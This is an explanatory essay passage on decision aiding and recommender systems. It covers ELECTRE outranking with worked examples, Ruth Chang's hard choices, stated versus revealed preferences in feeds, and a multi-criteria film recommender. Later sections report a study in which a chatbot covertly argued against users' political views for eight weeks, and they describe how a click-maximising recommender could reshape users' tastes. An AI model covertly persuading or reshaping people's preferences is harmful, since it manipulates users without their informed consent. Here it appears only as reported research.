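Roy (1996) explains in *Problematics as Guides in Decision Aiding* that a study can use several problematics in sequence. Recommender systems do this too, since removing posts that break a platform's rules is a kind of sorting. But most of them end in a ranking, and engineers choose that format before any user arrives. A user who would prefer a shortlist of three very different films usually can't ask for one.

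The engineers rank posts because a phone shows them one above another, and because few people want to study a comparison table before watching a two-minute video. Roy's analysts sometimes preferred ranking as well. In his example of a railway link, the other parties might not have accepted the decision-maker's favourite route, so identifying only the best route would have been of limited use. The analyst therefore planned a ranking that the decision-maker could recalculate with other weights or other assumptions about the future.

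In another example, an advertising agency wanted a ranking of magazines. The staff could pick a magazine from the top class, remove any that overlapped too much with it, then pick the next one left, and so on until the budget ran out. A platform does something similar when it stops one author from filling the page. But the agency's staff would use the ranking to draft campaigns, which they then discussed, whereas the user of a feed receives the ranking as the finished product and tends to favour whatever is at the top.

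### How outranking works

A weighted sum gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Paradigms and Challenges* notes that no approach based on a single overall score allows incomparability. This includes even careful scoring methods such as UTA*, which infers a person's scoring formula from a few options they have ranked.

Roy's pairwise method, ELECTRE, allows options to be incomparable. Roy (1968), in *Classement et choix en présence de points de vue multiples*, set out the first version, which later writers call ELECTRE I. For each pair of options, a and b, the analyst checks in both directions whether there is enough reason to call one at least as good as the other. If there is enough reason to call a at least as good as b, then a *outranks* b. If only a outranks b, a counts as better. If each outranks the other, they are equal, or "indifferent"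 in the field's terms. If neither outranks the other, they are incomparable.

*Electre Methods* (Figueira, Mousseau and Roy, 2005) suggests this approach for problems with at least three criteria, especially when the criteria are as different as noise and duration, or when the decision-maker will not let a gain on one criterion offset a loss on another.

In an invented example, a tenant scores three flats from 0 to 10 on four criteria. Higher scores are always better, so a 9 for commute means a short journey.

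| | Affordability | Commute | Quiet | Size | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Flat A | 9 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Flat B | 4 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Flat C | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |

By weighted sum, B comes first. ELECTRE I uses the same scores and weights differently, in three steps.

The first step measures *concordance*, the support for the claim that one flat is at least as good as another. It is the total weight of the criteria on which the claim is true:

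c(a, b) = the sum of the weights of all criteria j for which g_j(a) ≥ g_j(b)

Ties count in favour of both flats. Roy took the idea from Condorcet, the eighteenth-century theorist of voting. The weights act as votes rather than rates of exchange, so the size of a flat's lead on a criterion makes no difference at this stage. The tenant sets a threshold that the concordance must reach, here 0.6.

The second step is to check the criteria that oppose the claim. If the other flat is ahead by too much on any one of them (here, five points or more), that criterion acts as a *veto* and the claim fails, however much support it has. In his 1968 version, Roy divides the largest opposing gap by the length of the scale and accepts the claim if the result is no more than a threshold q. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the tenant's rule is the same as setting q at 0.4.

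| Claim | Criteria in support | Concordance | Largest opposing gap | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A outranks B | Affordability, quiet | 0.5 | 6 (commute) | No |
| B outranks A | Commute, size | 0.5 | 5 (affordability) | No |
| A outranks C | All four | 1.0 | None | Yes |
| B outranks C | Commute, quiet, size | 0.7 | 2 (affordability) | Yes |
| C outranks A | Commute, size (both ties) | 0.5 | 3 (affordability, quiet) | No |
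| C outranks B | Affordability | 0.3 | 6 (commute) | No |

A and B are therefore incomparable, and both are better than C.

The third step turns these results into a shortlist, which Roy called the *kernel*, a term from graph theory. Every flat left off the shortlist must be outranked by at least one flat on it, and no flat on the shortlist may outrank another. If the outranking relation contains no cycles, exactly one shortlist meets both conditions. To find it, the tenant keeps every flat that no other flat outranks, removes the flats those outrank, and repeats with the rest. The result here is {A, B}. Roy expected the choice between the remaining options to need further analysis, which would have taken too much work to carry out on every option. For example, the tenant might visit A and B but not C.

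Suppose the tenant gives money slightly more importance and changes the first two weights to 0.35 and 0.25. The weighted sums become 6.5 for A and 6.25 for B, so A overtakes B. The shortlist doesn't change, because A's concordance against B rises only to 0.55 and B still outranks C with 0.65. An adviser who recommended only B under the first weights and only A under the second would have been relying on a difference of 0.05 that the tenant could hardly have judged.

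Then a fourth flat, D, comes on the market, with scores of 10, 10, 1 and 8. It is cheap, close to work and large, but it is above a nightclub. Its weighted sum is 7.8, well ahead of the others. D has a concordance of 0.8 against both A and B, but it trails A by seven points and B by five on quiet, so the veto stops it from outranking either. Neither A nor B outranks D, because they beat it only on quiet. The new shortlist is {A, B, D}.

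The veto is less strict than a filter. A filter that excluded every flat scoring below 3 for quiet would have removed D. The veto keeps D on the list but stops its other advantages from eliminating the quieter flats. Some tenants will find three flats less helpful than one clear winner, but the tenant now knows that the choice depends on whether they can sleep above a nightclub, which they could not have learned from the figure of 7.8.

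### What can go wrong with the shortlist

A sceptic could say that Roy has replaced one set of arbitrary numbers with several. The veto threshold has a large effect on the result. If it is six or seven points, D outranks B and the shortlist is {A, D}. If it is eight, D outranks every other flat and is the only one left.

Figueira and his co-authors accept that the thresholds have no true values, and again advise analysts to draw only conclusions that hold under every reasonable setting. In this example, C is ruled out under any weights and thresholds because A is at least as good on every criterion. D stays on the list at all the settings above. Whether A and B stay depends on how much noise the tenant can bear. This advice is good but incomplete, because somebody still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

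Roy's advice for a shortlist that is too long is harder to defend. He wrote that a long list shows the points of view conflict too much for the chosen thresholds to produce a useful synthesis, and that the usual remedy is to relax one or both. If the thresholds require only half the votes and allow no veto, the procedure always ends with a single option, apart from ties. An analyst who keeps relaxing the thresholds until one flat is left therefore hides the conflict that the method was supposed to reveal.

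Cycles are another difficulty. Outranking need not be transitive. F can outrank G, and G can outrank H, without F outranking H. H can even outrank F. With the original weights and thresholds, this happens if F scores 5, 6, 9 and 9, G scores 7, 5, 6 and 6, and H scores 6, 7, 5 and 5. No opposing gap reaches five points, so F outranks G and G outranks H, each with a concordance of 0.7, and H outranks F with a concordance of 0.6.

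Roy replied in 1968 that cycles are rare because they need very particular conditions. When one did occur, he merged its members into a single item, because their relations with each other don't distinguish them. The analyst can then pick one or postpone the choice. This reasoning isn't always convincing. F's weighted sum is 6.9, while G and H have 6.0 and 5.9, so a tenant might reasonably refuse to treat the three as interchangeable. Figueira and his co-authors concede that merging can be criticized. A later version, ELECTRE IS, takes account of how firmly each outranking holds before it treats options as tied.

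The shortlist can also depend on which options are available. Suppose a cheap, badly located flat E scores 9, 2, 4 and 4, and only B, C and E are on the market. B outranks C, and C outranks E, but B does not outrank E because E is five points more affordable. The shortlist is {B, E}. If the landlord withdraws B, the shortlist becomes {C}, so E loses its place although nothing about it has changed. With weighted sums and fixed scales, by contrast, adding or removing a flat never changes the order of the others.

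One reply is that the comparison between C and E is the same in both cases. E was on the first list because C, the only flat that outranked it, had been eliminated, and Roy requires each rejected flat to be outranked by one that is still available. Once B is gone, C is available again, so the tenant has a reason to drop E.

Sorting avoids the problem, because it compares each flat with fixed standards and not with the other flats on offer.

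Figueira and his co-authors consider ELECTRE I useful mainly for theory and teaching, because real scores are rarely precise and rarely share one scale. Later versions allow a separate veto threshold for each criterion and ignore differences too small to matter.

### Ruth Chang on hard choices

When ELECTRE I classes flats A and B as incomparable, that result depends on the model, and better information or another threshold might put one flat ahead. Ruth Chang, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, makes a stronger claim about some choices. In *Human in the Loop!*, she defines a *hard choice* as one between options that can be compared, although neither is better and they are not equally good. Such options are *on a par*, which usually means that each is better in some respects and they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Her examples include whether to become a physician or an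 architect, and whether to live in the city or the country.

Parity resembles Roy's incomparability, but Chang distinguishes the two. For her, parity is a result of comparing options, alongside "better", "worse" and "equal". Options that truly cannot be compared lie outside rational choice, so a person may flip a coin between them, as they may under uncertainty. Chang argues that in a hard choice, the relation between the options never makes a coin flip permissible.

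*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains how philosophers use a small improvement to test for such cases. Suppose double glazing raises flat A's score for quiet from 8 to 9. If A and B were equally good before, the improved A must be better than B. If the tenant, fully informed, still prefers neither, they were not equal. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because if the totals had been equal, the double glazing would put A ahead by 0.2. Under ELECTRE I the flats remain incomparable, since each still has a concordance of 0.5.

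A minority of philosophers and decision theorists hold that hard choices are hard only because people don't know enough. If they are right, one of the two flats is better, and a system with more data might find out which. Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, answers with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Even a perfect forecast of both outcomes would seem to leave the student torn. The example is persuasive about the student, but it doesn't show how many everyday choices are like his. Many tenants who hesitate between two flats may only need more information, which they could get by trying the commute.

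#### What a machine should do with a hard choice

Chang argues in the New Statesman (2021) that current AI is built on the mistake of treating values like lengths or weights, when no common unit measures both the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding a newborn. She wants designers to build systems that recognise hard choices and hand them to people.

People then resolve these hard choices by commitment. Chang told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that someone who commits to being a philosopher gains a reason to be a philosopher rather than a lawyer, even though the earlier reasons had not settled the matter. She holds that a machine cannot make that commitment for a person. Roy's analyst would respond to a shortlist of two with further study, and if that study put one option ahead, the choice was never hard in Chang's sense.

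Chang still proposes systems that make choices for people, but that stop at the hard ones. She rejects restricting technology to being "a mere aid" to human decisions, partly because no government could enforce the restriction worldwide, and partly because social media algorithms already decide what news people read.

Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which Chang and a team of engineers and philosophers are testing this with simplified models. In recruitment, for example, the system would flag a hard choice between two differently qualified candidates. The hiring committee would then say which values matter most in this case, and its answer would shape how the algorithm works in future. The team is also prototyping an app that uses a language model to check whether a personal choice is hard, guide the user through the values at stake and ask what they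 might commit to.

Cherwell's interviewer suggested that a system which ignores parity would go wrong only in the hard cases. Chang replied with a comparison to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these choices need be bad, but a child who always goes along with them becomes the person the parents wanted. The comparison works well for careers but less well for a film on a Tuesday evening. Wang thinks it is entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily when a choice is light, such as between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Chang could answer that a feed makes thousands of light choices for the same person, and that their combined effect may be significant.

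#### Detecting a hard choice

Wang agrees with Chang that AI systems miss hard choices, but objects that she does not say which kinds of AI she means or what exactly goes wrong. His own account concerns systems that optimise for several objectives. Combining the objectives into a single reward assumes that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This keeps too many options, including some that almost anyone would easily reject. A flat with scores of 1, 1, 9 and 1 would survive alongside A, B and D because it is the quietest. ELECTRE I removes that flat because A outranks it with a concordance of 0.8 and trails it by only one point on quiet.

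Wang sketches a remedy that does not require outranking. The system would use several scoring formulas with slightly different weights, each a reasonable way to balance the objectives. If they all rank the same option first, the system chooses it. If they disagree, the choice is hard. For the first three flats, the tenant's two sets of weights could serve as the formulas. One ranks B first, the other ranks A first, and both rank C last, so the choice between A and B is hard.

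This design misses the problem with flat D, which is above the nightclub. Both sets of weights give D 7.8 and put it first, so the system would choose it without flagging anything. Varying the weights slightly shows when a person is unsure how much of one criterion to trade for another, but not when they refuse to trade sleep for floor space at any rate close to those. A designer could add a veto or include formulas that weight quiet much more heavily, but would then face Roy's question of where to set the limits. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual exploration and has not tested whether it is technically feasible.

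Wang also does not think a system should hand back every hard choice it finds. A self-driving car that returned control to the driver at each one would be dangerous and pointless. He would concentrate on decisions that come neither very often nor very fast, such as renting a flat. Ordering the individual posts in a feed happens too often and too fast, but the choice of weights behind the feed comes up rarely enough that someone could ask the user to make it.

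## Preferences inferred from behaviour

Platforms rarely ask users how to set a feed's weights, and instead infer what users want from what they do. Economists call this *revealed preference*. If a shopper takes an apple when they could have had a pear, the inference is that they liked the apple better. A learned recommender applies the same reasoning to clicks, viewing time and shares.

Inferring preferences from behaviour works only if users already have preferences, their behaviour reveals them, and one score per item is enough to record them. Roy's constructivist approach does not require preferences to exist beforehand, and ELECTRE compares options without reducing each to a single score. The assumption that behaviour reveals preferences is the easiest of the three to test, and platforms and academics have tested it many times.

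### Two fields that model preferences

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that builds preference models from data. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) compares it with the field Roy founded.

| | Preference learning | Decision aiding |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | A whole population's, with good results on average | One person's, or those of a well-identified group |
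| Data | Plentiful but noisy | Sparse but cleaner |
| Contact with the person | Less emphasis | At the core of the method |
| What the model should match | A presumed "ground truth" that generated the data | No such truth, because the preferences take shape during the work |

They go a little further than Roy, who allowed for some firm convictions. They write that a decision-maker's preferences among the options do not exist before the decision aiding begins.

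The two fields have also moved closer together, mostly because analysts have started to infer preferences too. People find it hard to supply weights, partly because each rate of exchange in a weighted sum has to hold along the whole scale. A 1967 survey already listed 24 methods for estimating such formulas, which Hüllermeier and Słowiński take as proof of the difficulty. People find it easier to give examples, such as a ranking of a few options, from which an analyst using UTA works out a scoring formula. Psychologists have found that people are more confident making decisions than explaining them, which is a reasonable argument for learning from behaviour. Hüllermeier and Słowiński count the choices people make on the Internet as rich information about their preferences.

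UTA still differs from a feed because the person helps check the result. That check is needed because many formulas usually fit the same examples. Suppose the tenant choosing between flats A and B rents B, which has the shorter commute and is also larger. Either advantage could explain the choice, and the difference between them matters only once the tenant starts working from home. An analyst can ask the tenant which one mattered, but a system with data only on the lease has to guess or wait for more leases.

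### What one score leaves out

Click records don't show when a person could not decide. If a viewer hesitates between two films for ten minutes and then picks one at random, the platform logs a preference. In *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*, Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014) explain that numbers can represent a person's preferences only under precise conditions. Even then, the numbers may convey only order. A score of 8 against 4 would then mean that the first option is better, not that it is twice as good, and a system that adds such scores relies on information the scores don't contain.

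Systems that learn from other people's ratings do not have to rank every item. *Tailored Recommendations* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2020) shows this with a small example in which a user has rated three items out of ten, and two other people have rated five.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 3 | 4 | 6 | – | – |
| Person 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
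| Prediction by collaborative filtering | – | – | – | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Even mix of persons 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar taste. In this example, the user's ratings correlate with person 1's and not at all with person 2's, so the method gives person 2's ratings no weight and ranks e first, even though both of the other people rated c above e. Danan and colleagues instead look for a mix of the other people's ratings that reproduces the user's own. An even mix does so exactly, and it ranks d first.

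With fewer ratings, many mixes fit. The most cautious version of Danan and colleagues' method then ranks one item above another only if it ranks higher under every mix that fits, and leaves the other pairs unranked. When they remove several ratings from the example, the only rankings left are c above a, and d above b above a. This resembles Roy's incomparability, but the cause here is missing data, whereas the tenant's flats A and B stayed incomparable with every score filled in. Danan and colleagues also assume the ratings are truthful, and a click is much weaker evidence than a rating.

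### Clicks that people do not endorse

Suppose a platform shows items X and Y to 1,000 viewers each. X gets clicks from 300 viewers, but only 60 of them say afterwards that they were glad to have seen it. Y gets clicks from 120, and 108 of them say they were glad. The platform would put X first if it ranked by clicks, but Y first if it counted only clicks from viewers who were glad to have seen the item.

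Suppose an unendorsed click is worth e times an endorsed one. Ranking by clicks sets e to 1, and ranking by endorsed clicks sets it to 0. X has 240 unendorsed clicks and scores 60 + 240e, while Y scores 108 + 12e, so X leads only if e is above about 0.21. Viewing data can't reveal e. Like the mayor's w, it expresses a judgment, here about how much a viewing counts if the viewer wouldn't defend it.

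Endorsements have faults too. Viewers may praise the documentary because they would like to be people who watch documentaries, and most viewers never give an opinion. Still, one possible explanation for the gap between 30% and 6% is that people often click on things they don't want.

### Crisps and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. A host who relies on revealed preference will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host moves it somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would have welcomed a refill.

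Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. The user sees one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side and the user goes straight on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It gains an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Time away from the platform is worth W per item. For a user who visits at all, the averages are:

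session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items the user then consumes on impulse, each of which wastes time worth W. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If the expected net benefit is negative, the reflective side keeps the user away altogether.

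With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give these results for five invented feeds:

| Feed | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 items | 3.0 |
| Moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 items | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 items | 0.2 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | No visit | 0 |

An engineer who tests the second and third feeds against the starting point will see sessions grow from five items to six in both tests. One change made users better off and the other worse off, but the engineer can't tell from session length which did which. If the engineer keeps increasing moreishness because session length is improving, sessions will keep growing until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves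 the user with no net benefit. When moreish items are also more valuable, as a funnier video might be, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while, but the setting with the longest sessions still leaves the user with no net benefit.

In this model, the platform's only objective is its users' well-being. It fails because it infers their preferences incorrectly, so changing the business model alone would not solve the problem.

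The table also shows how little a platform learns from return visits. The user returns to every feed except the last, including the one that is barely worth the visit. If people judge the benefit accurately, as the model assumes, their return shows only that the benefit is above zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues have to choose which side of the user counts, and they choose the reflective side. Many people would agree with that choice about crisps, but someone who enjoys an idle hour of videos might resent it. They also keep part of the approach they criticise. Their model fixes the reflective side's values before the user arrives, so the preferences already exist and only the evidence for them is bad. Roy also questioned whether preferences exist in advance.

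### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines whether users want what an engagement-based feed gives them. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated each tweet, in random order and without being told which list it came from. Among other things, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

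Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers typically vary, and 0.2 is usually considered a small difference.) But they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 lower, and those tweets were much angrier. Across all tweets, the algorithm's selection expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

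Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. If time spent revealed what people want, participants should have clearly preferred the algorithm's tweets. They preferred them only slightly, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Still, the overall result does not entirely discredit engagement data, because critics who expected users to reject the algorithmic feed would have to explain why they liked it slightly better.

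Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that each person said they wanted. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side were about as common as before. The researchers then tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without such attacks. This greatly reduced the attacks without giving readers more tweets from their own side, but the improvement came from a value the researchers had added, not from the participants' answers.

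The study had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Answering yes, no or indifferent to twenty tweets in a row is also a weak test of what somebody wants on reflection, since nothing in the survey prompted anyone to consider a reason against their answer.

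### Ranking by what users say

Platforms have begun to add survey answers to their rankings. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Judged by their answers, only 48.3% of the videos picked out by Meta's existing rules for guessing people's interests were real matches. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the new model to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, cut low ones by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%.

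So ranking by stated preferences did not reduce engagement at Meta. This fits the range of Kleinberg and colleagues' model where benefit and engagement rise together, but it doesn't show how Meta would act where the two diverge. All the successful uses of the survey model that Meta describes improved user retention. The company might not have adopted a change that made people happier but led them to log off earlier.

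A second Meta project makes that priority explicit. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, predicted next-day return better than clicks and similar signals did, and better than asking whether the video was worth the viewer's time. The question about returning is the better one for a platform that wants people to come back, but "was it worth your time?" seems closer to what a user values, even though answers to the two are strongly correlated (0.63).

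A more basic obstacle is the shortage of data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of these questions. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The question also appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who swipe away at once are never asked.

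With so few answers, a platform has to predict how everyone else would have answered, and it does so from their behaviour. Meta's survey model uses the main system's predictions about user behaviour as inputs. This works because behaviour contains information about satisfaction. Li and colleagues found that viewers who said they were satisfied with a video engaged with it more than they usually did, and that dissatisfied viewers engaged less. Surveys at this scale correct the inference from behaviour but do not replace it.

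Other evidence favours behavioural data. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains compared with a single bestseller list for everybody, although some gained much more than others. These were gains in consumer surplus, the value people get from purchases beyond what they pay. Economists usually estimate it from what people choose, so the finding partly assumes that choices reveal preferences. That assumption seems safer for buying a product than for watching the next video, because a buyer has to stop and pay.

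Studies that let people arrange a feed themselves have found larger gaps. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults put together themselves with a feed designed to maximise engagement. The overlap was smaller than for feeds in random order. Participants explicitly preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. Unlike the third feed in the Twitter audit, the participants' feeds kept exposure to opposing views at a similar level.

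Results also depend on how researchers ask. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. Another group set up their feeds by hand through a structured procedure, and their preferences were split almost evenly. If people's stated preferences already existed before they were asked, the method of asking should matter less than it did here. But the interview may just have been better at measuring existing preferences, and these results can't settle which explanation is right.

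### Do recommenders change what they measure?

A recommender may change its users' preferences in the course of measuring them. Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of cooking clips and 40% of political clips, and that a month of political clips would permanently raise the second figure to 70%, while the first would stay at 50% regardless. A system that maximises the chance of the next click would show cooking, but one that maximises clicks over a year would show politics from the start, because one month at 40% and eleven at 70% average 67.5%.

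The second system changes the viewer's tastes because doing so gets more clicks, though nobody told it to. By the end of the year, the feed matches the tastes it has produced very well, but it matches the viewer's January tastes less well than cooking would have. Roy's standard of consistency with a person's values had the same gap, but an analyst and a mayor can at least notice the shift and talk about it, whereas a recommender that learns only from clicks records the new tastes as better data.

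Most of the evidence on how often this happens concerns political attitudes, not tastes in video. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction.

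Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effect. The platforms differ, but switching off an algorithm may also not undo the effects of having switched it on. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts they have seen in their feeds. If so, a user who returns to a chronological feed still sees accounts that the algorithm introduced, so comparing the two feeds will miss part of the algorithm's influence.

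Researchers have also changed the ranking itself. A study in *Science*, covered by The Decoder in *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, altered the feeds of 1,256 American users of X and found that the order of posts directly affected hostility between political camps. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, describes a longer test with 9,386 people during the 2024 presidential election. For six months, a browser extension gave some of them one of five alternative rankings on three platforms at once. Polarization fell without a drop in engagement. Any ranking a platform chooses is therefore likely to influence its users' attitudes somewhat, and engagement figures won't show in which direction.

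#### Eight weeks of quiet argument

These effects are by-products of ranking. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a system tries to change people's minds on purpose in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, let people use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. A control group used the ordinary chatbot. A third group did too, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

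The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, that would be about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers measured this effect straight after the conversation, so some of it may have faded. In a side experiment, a chatbot that spoke favourably about social media shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained after three weeks.

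Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to create openings. But even among people who heard the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

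The small effect is reassuring about chatbots that slip an opinion into a conversation about something else, but less so about feeds. A chatbot has to wait for the user to mention money or work, whereas a feed chooses everything on the screen. This may be why seven weeks of X's algorithm detectably affected users' opinions without any instruction to persuade.

Participants in the open conversation recognised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, rating it 1.55 standard deviations higher on this than people who had chatted about autumn. It still shifted their views by 21 points. This raises a different problem, because Roy and his successors relied heavily on openness to separate aid from manipulation. The chatbot had instructions to argue against whatever the person believed, so it gave supporters of basic income the case against and opponents the case for. An analyst who also had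 to look for counterarguments to the advice would have had to give each group the case for its own view as well.

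## Recommenders designed to help people work out what they want

Some researchers, including several from Roy's own laboratory, have tried to design recommenders that work more like Roy's analyst than a feed that learns only from clicks or a chatbot that argues against whatever a person believes. Some of these systems ask people to judge options on several criteria. Others defend a proposal when someone objects to it, or look for arguments that would change the person's mind. Most of these designs keep the explicit model that Roy asked for, but they account less well for his idea that preferences form partly while the person is being helped to decide.

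### A film recommender with four criteria

Two people can give the same film a B+, one for the story and the other for the camerawork, and a system that records only the grade will treat them as alike. Lakiotaki, Matsatsinis and Tsoukiàs (2011), in *Multi-Criteria User Modeling in Recommender Systems*, wanted to learn why people like a film as well as how much. They used data from Yahoo! Movies, where people graded films from F to A+ overall and on acting, story, direction and visuals. They converted these grades to numbers from 1 to 13. After they dropped incomplete ratings and users who had rated fewer than five films, they had 62,156 ratings of 976 films by 6,078 users, or about ten films each.

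For every user, the system puts five films in order of their overall grades. UTA* then looks for a scoring formula that would produce the same order:

U(film) = u₁(acting) + u₂(story) + u₃(direction) + u₄(visuals)

Each u is a value function made of straight segments. It gives the worst grade a value of 0 and never falls as the grade improves. A film with the top grade on every criterion scores 1 in total, so the value of the top grade on each criterion is that criterion's weight.

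UTA* finds these functions by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Each film must outscore the next one in the user's order by at least a small margin, and tied films must have equal scores. People are not perfectly consistent, so the program can raise or lower any film's score by an error, and it finds the functions that keep the total error smallest. Often many sets of functions do equally well, so UTA* finds the one that gives acting the most weight, does the same for each of the other criteria, and averages the results.

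An invented example with two criteria, story and visuals, and straight-line value functions shows how this works. Story has weight w and visuals have weight 1 − w.

| Film | Story | Visuals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 13 | 4 | 0.25 + 0.75w |
| Q | 7 | 10 | 0.75 − 0.25w |
| R | 1 | 13 | 1 − w |

Suppose a viewer ranks them Q, P, R. Leaving aside the small margin, Q beats P only if w is below 0.5, and P beats R only if w is above about 0.43. UTA* averages the two extremes and gives story a weight of about 0.46. If the viewer had put P ahead of Q, w could have been anything from 0.5 to 1, and the average would have been 0.75. Swapping two films can therefore change the estimate a lot, and the real system estimates four weights from only five films.

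The system next sorts users into groups with similar weights. To predict how a user would grade a new film, it uses only the grades of other members of the group. For each film that two users have both rated, it measures the distance between them on all five grades, then averages those distances. An average distance of d becomes a similarity of 1/(1 + d), and the prediction is the average of the other members' grades for the new film, weighted by similarity. If one member at distance 1 gave the film a 12 and another at distance 3 gave it a 9, their similarities are 0.5 and 0.25, and the prediction is 11.

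Lakiotaki and colleagues tested the predictions on films they had held back. This table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted grade and the real one.

| Grades used to compare users | No groups | 30 groups | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade only | 2.464 | 1.772 | 1.451 |
| All five grades, by distance | 1.490 | 0.819 | 0.637 |

The best method's error was about three quarters lower than the simplest method's, but it predicted the order of each user's films only slightly better. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders agree completely, rose from 0.865 to 0.896. The better predictions helped much more with deciding which films to recommend. The simplest method picked out 28% of the films that users graded A− or higher, and the best one picked out 88%. So the gain matters more to a system that sorts films than to one that ranks them.

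It is less clear that the weights describe what people value. The four criteria were closely correlated, with coefficients from 0.78 to 0.87, so people who admired a film's direction usually admired its story too. When criteria are this closely correlated, it is hard to tell from a ranking which of them mattered. Grouping users by their weights helped even the method that compared them on overall grades alone, so the weights must contain useful information, but they might partly reflect people's grading habits.

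Lakiotaki and colleagues write that "aiding" means the model supports the decision-maker and "in no case substitutes" for them, but also that an accurate recommender would ideally be able to "act on behalf of the user". Their design is better suited to acting for users than to supporting them. Yahoo fixed the criteria in advance, so a parent who cares mainly about whether a film will frighten a six-year-old has no way to say so. The system uses the weights only to group users, and success means predicting grades that people have already given. Users who disagree with a prediction can enter their own grade, but they can't correct the weights behind it. If the error is unusually large, the system runs UTA* again and may move them to another group.

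### Recommendation as a conversation

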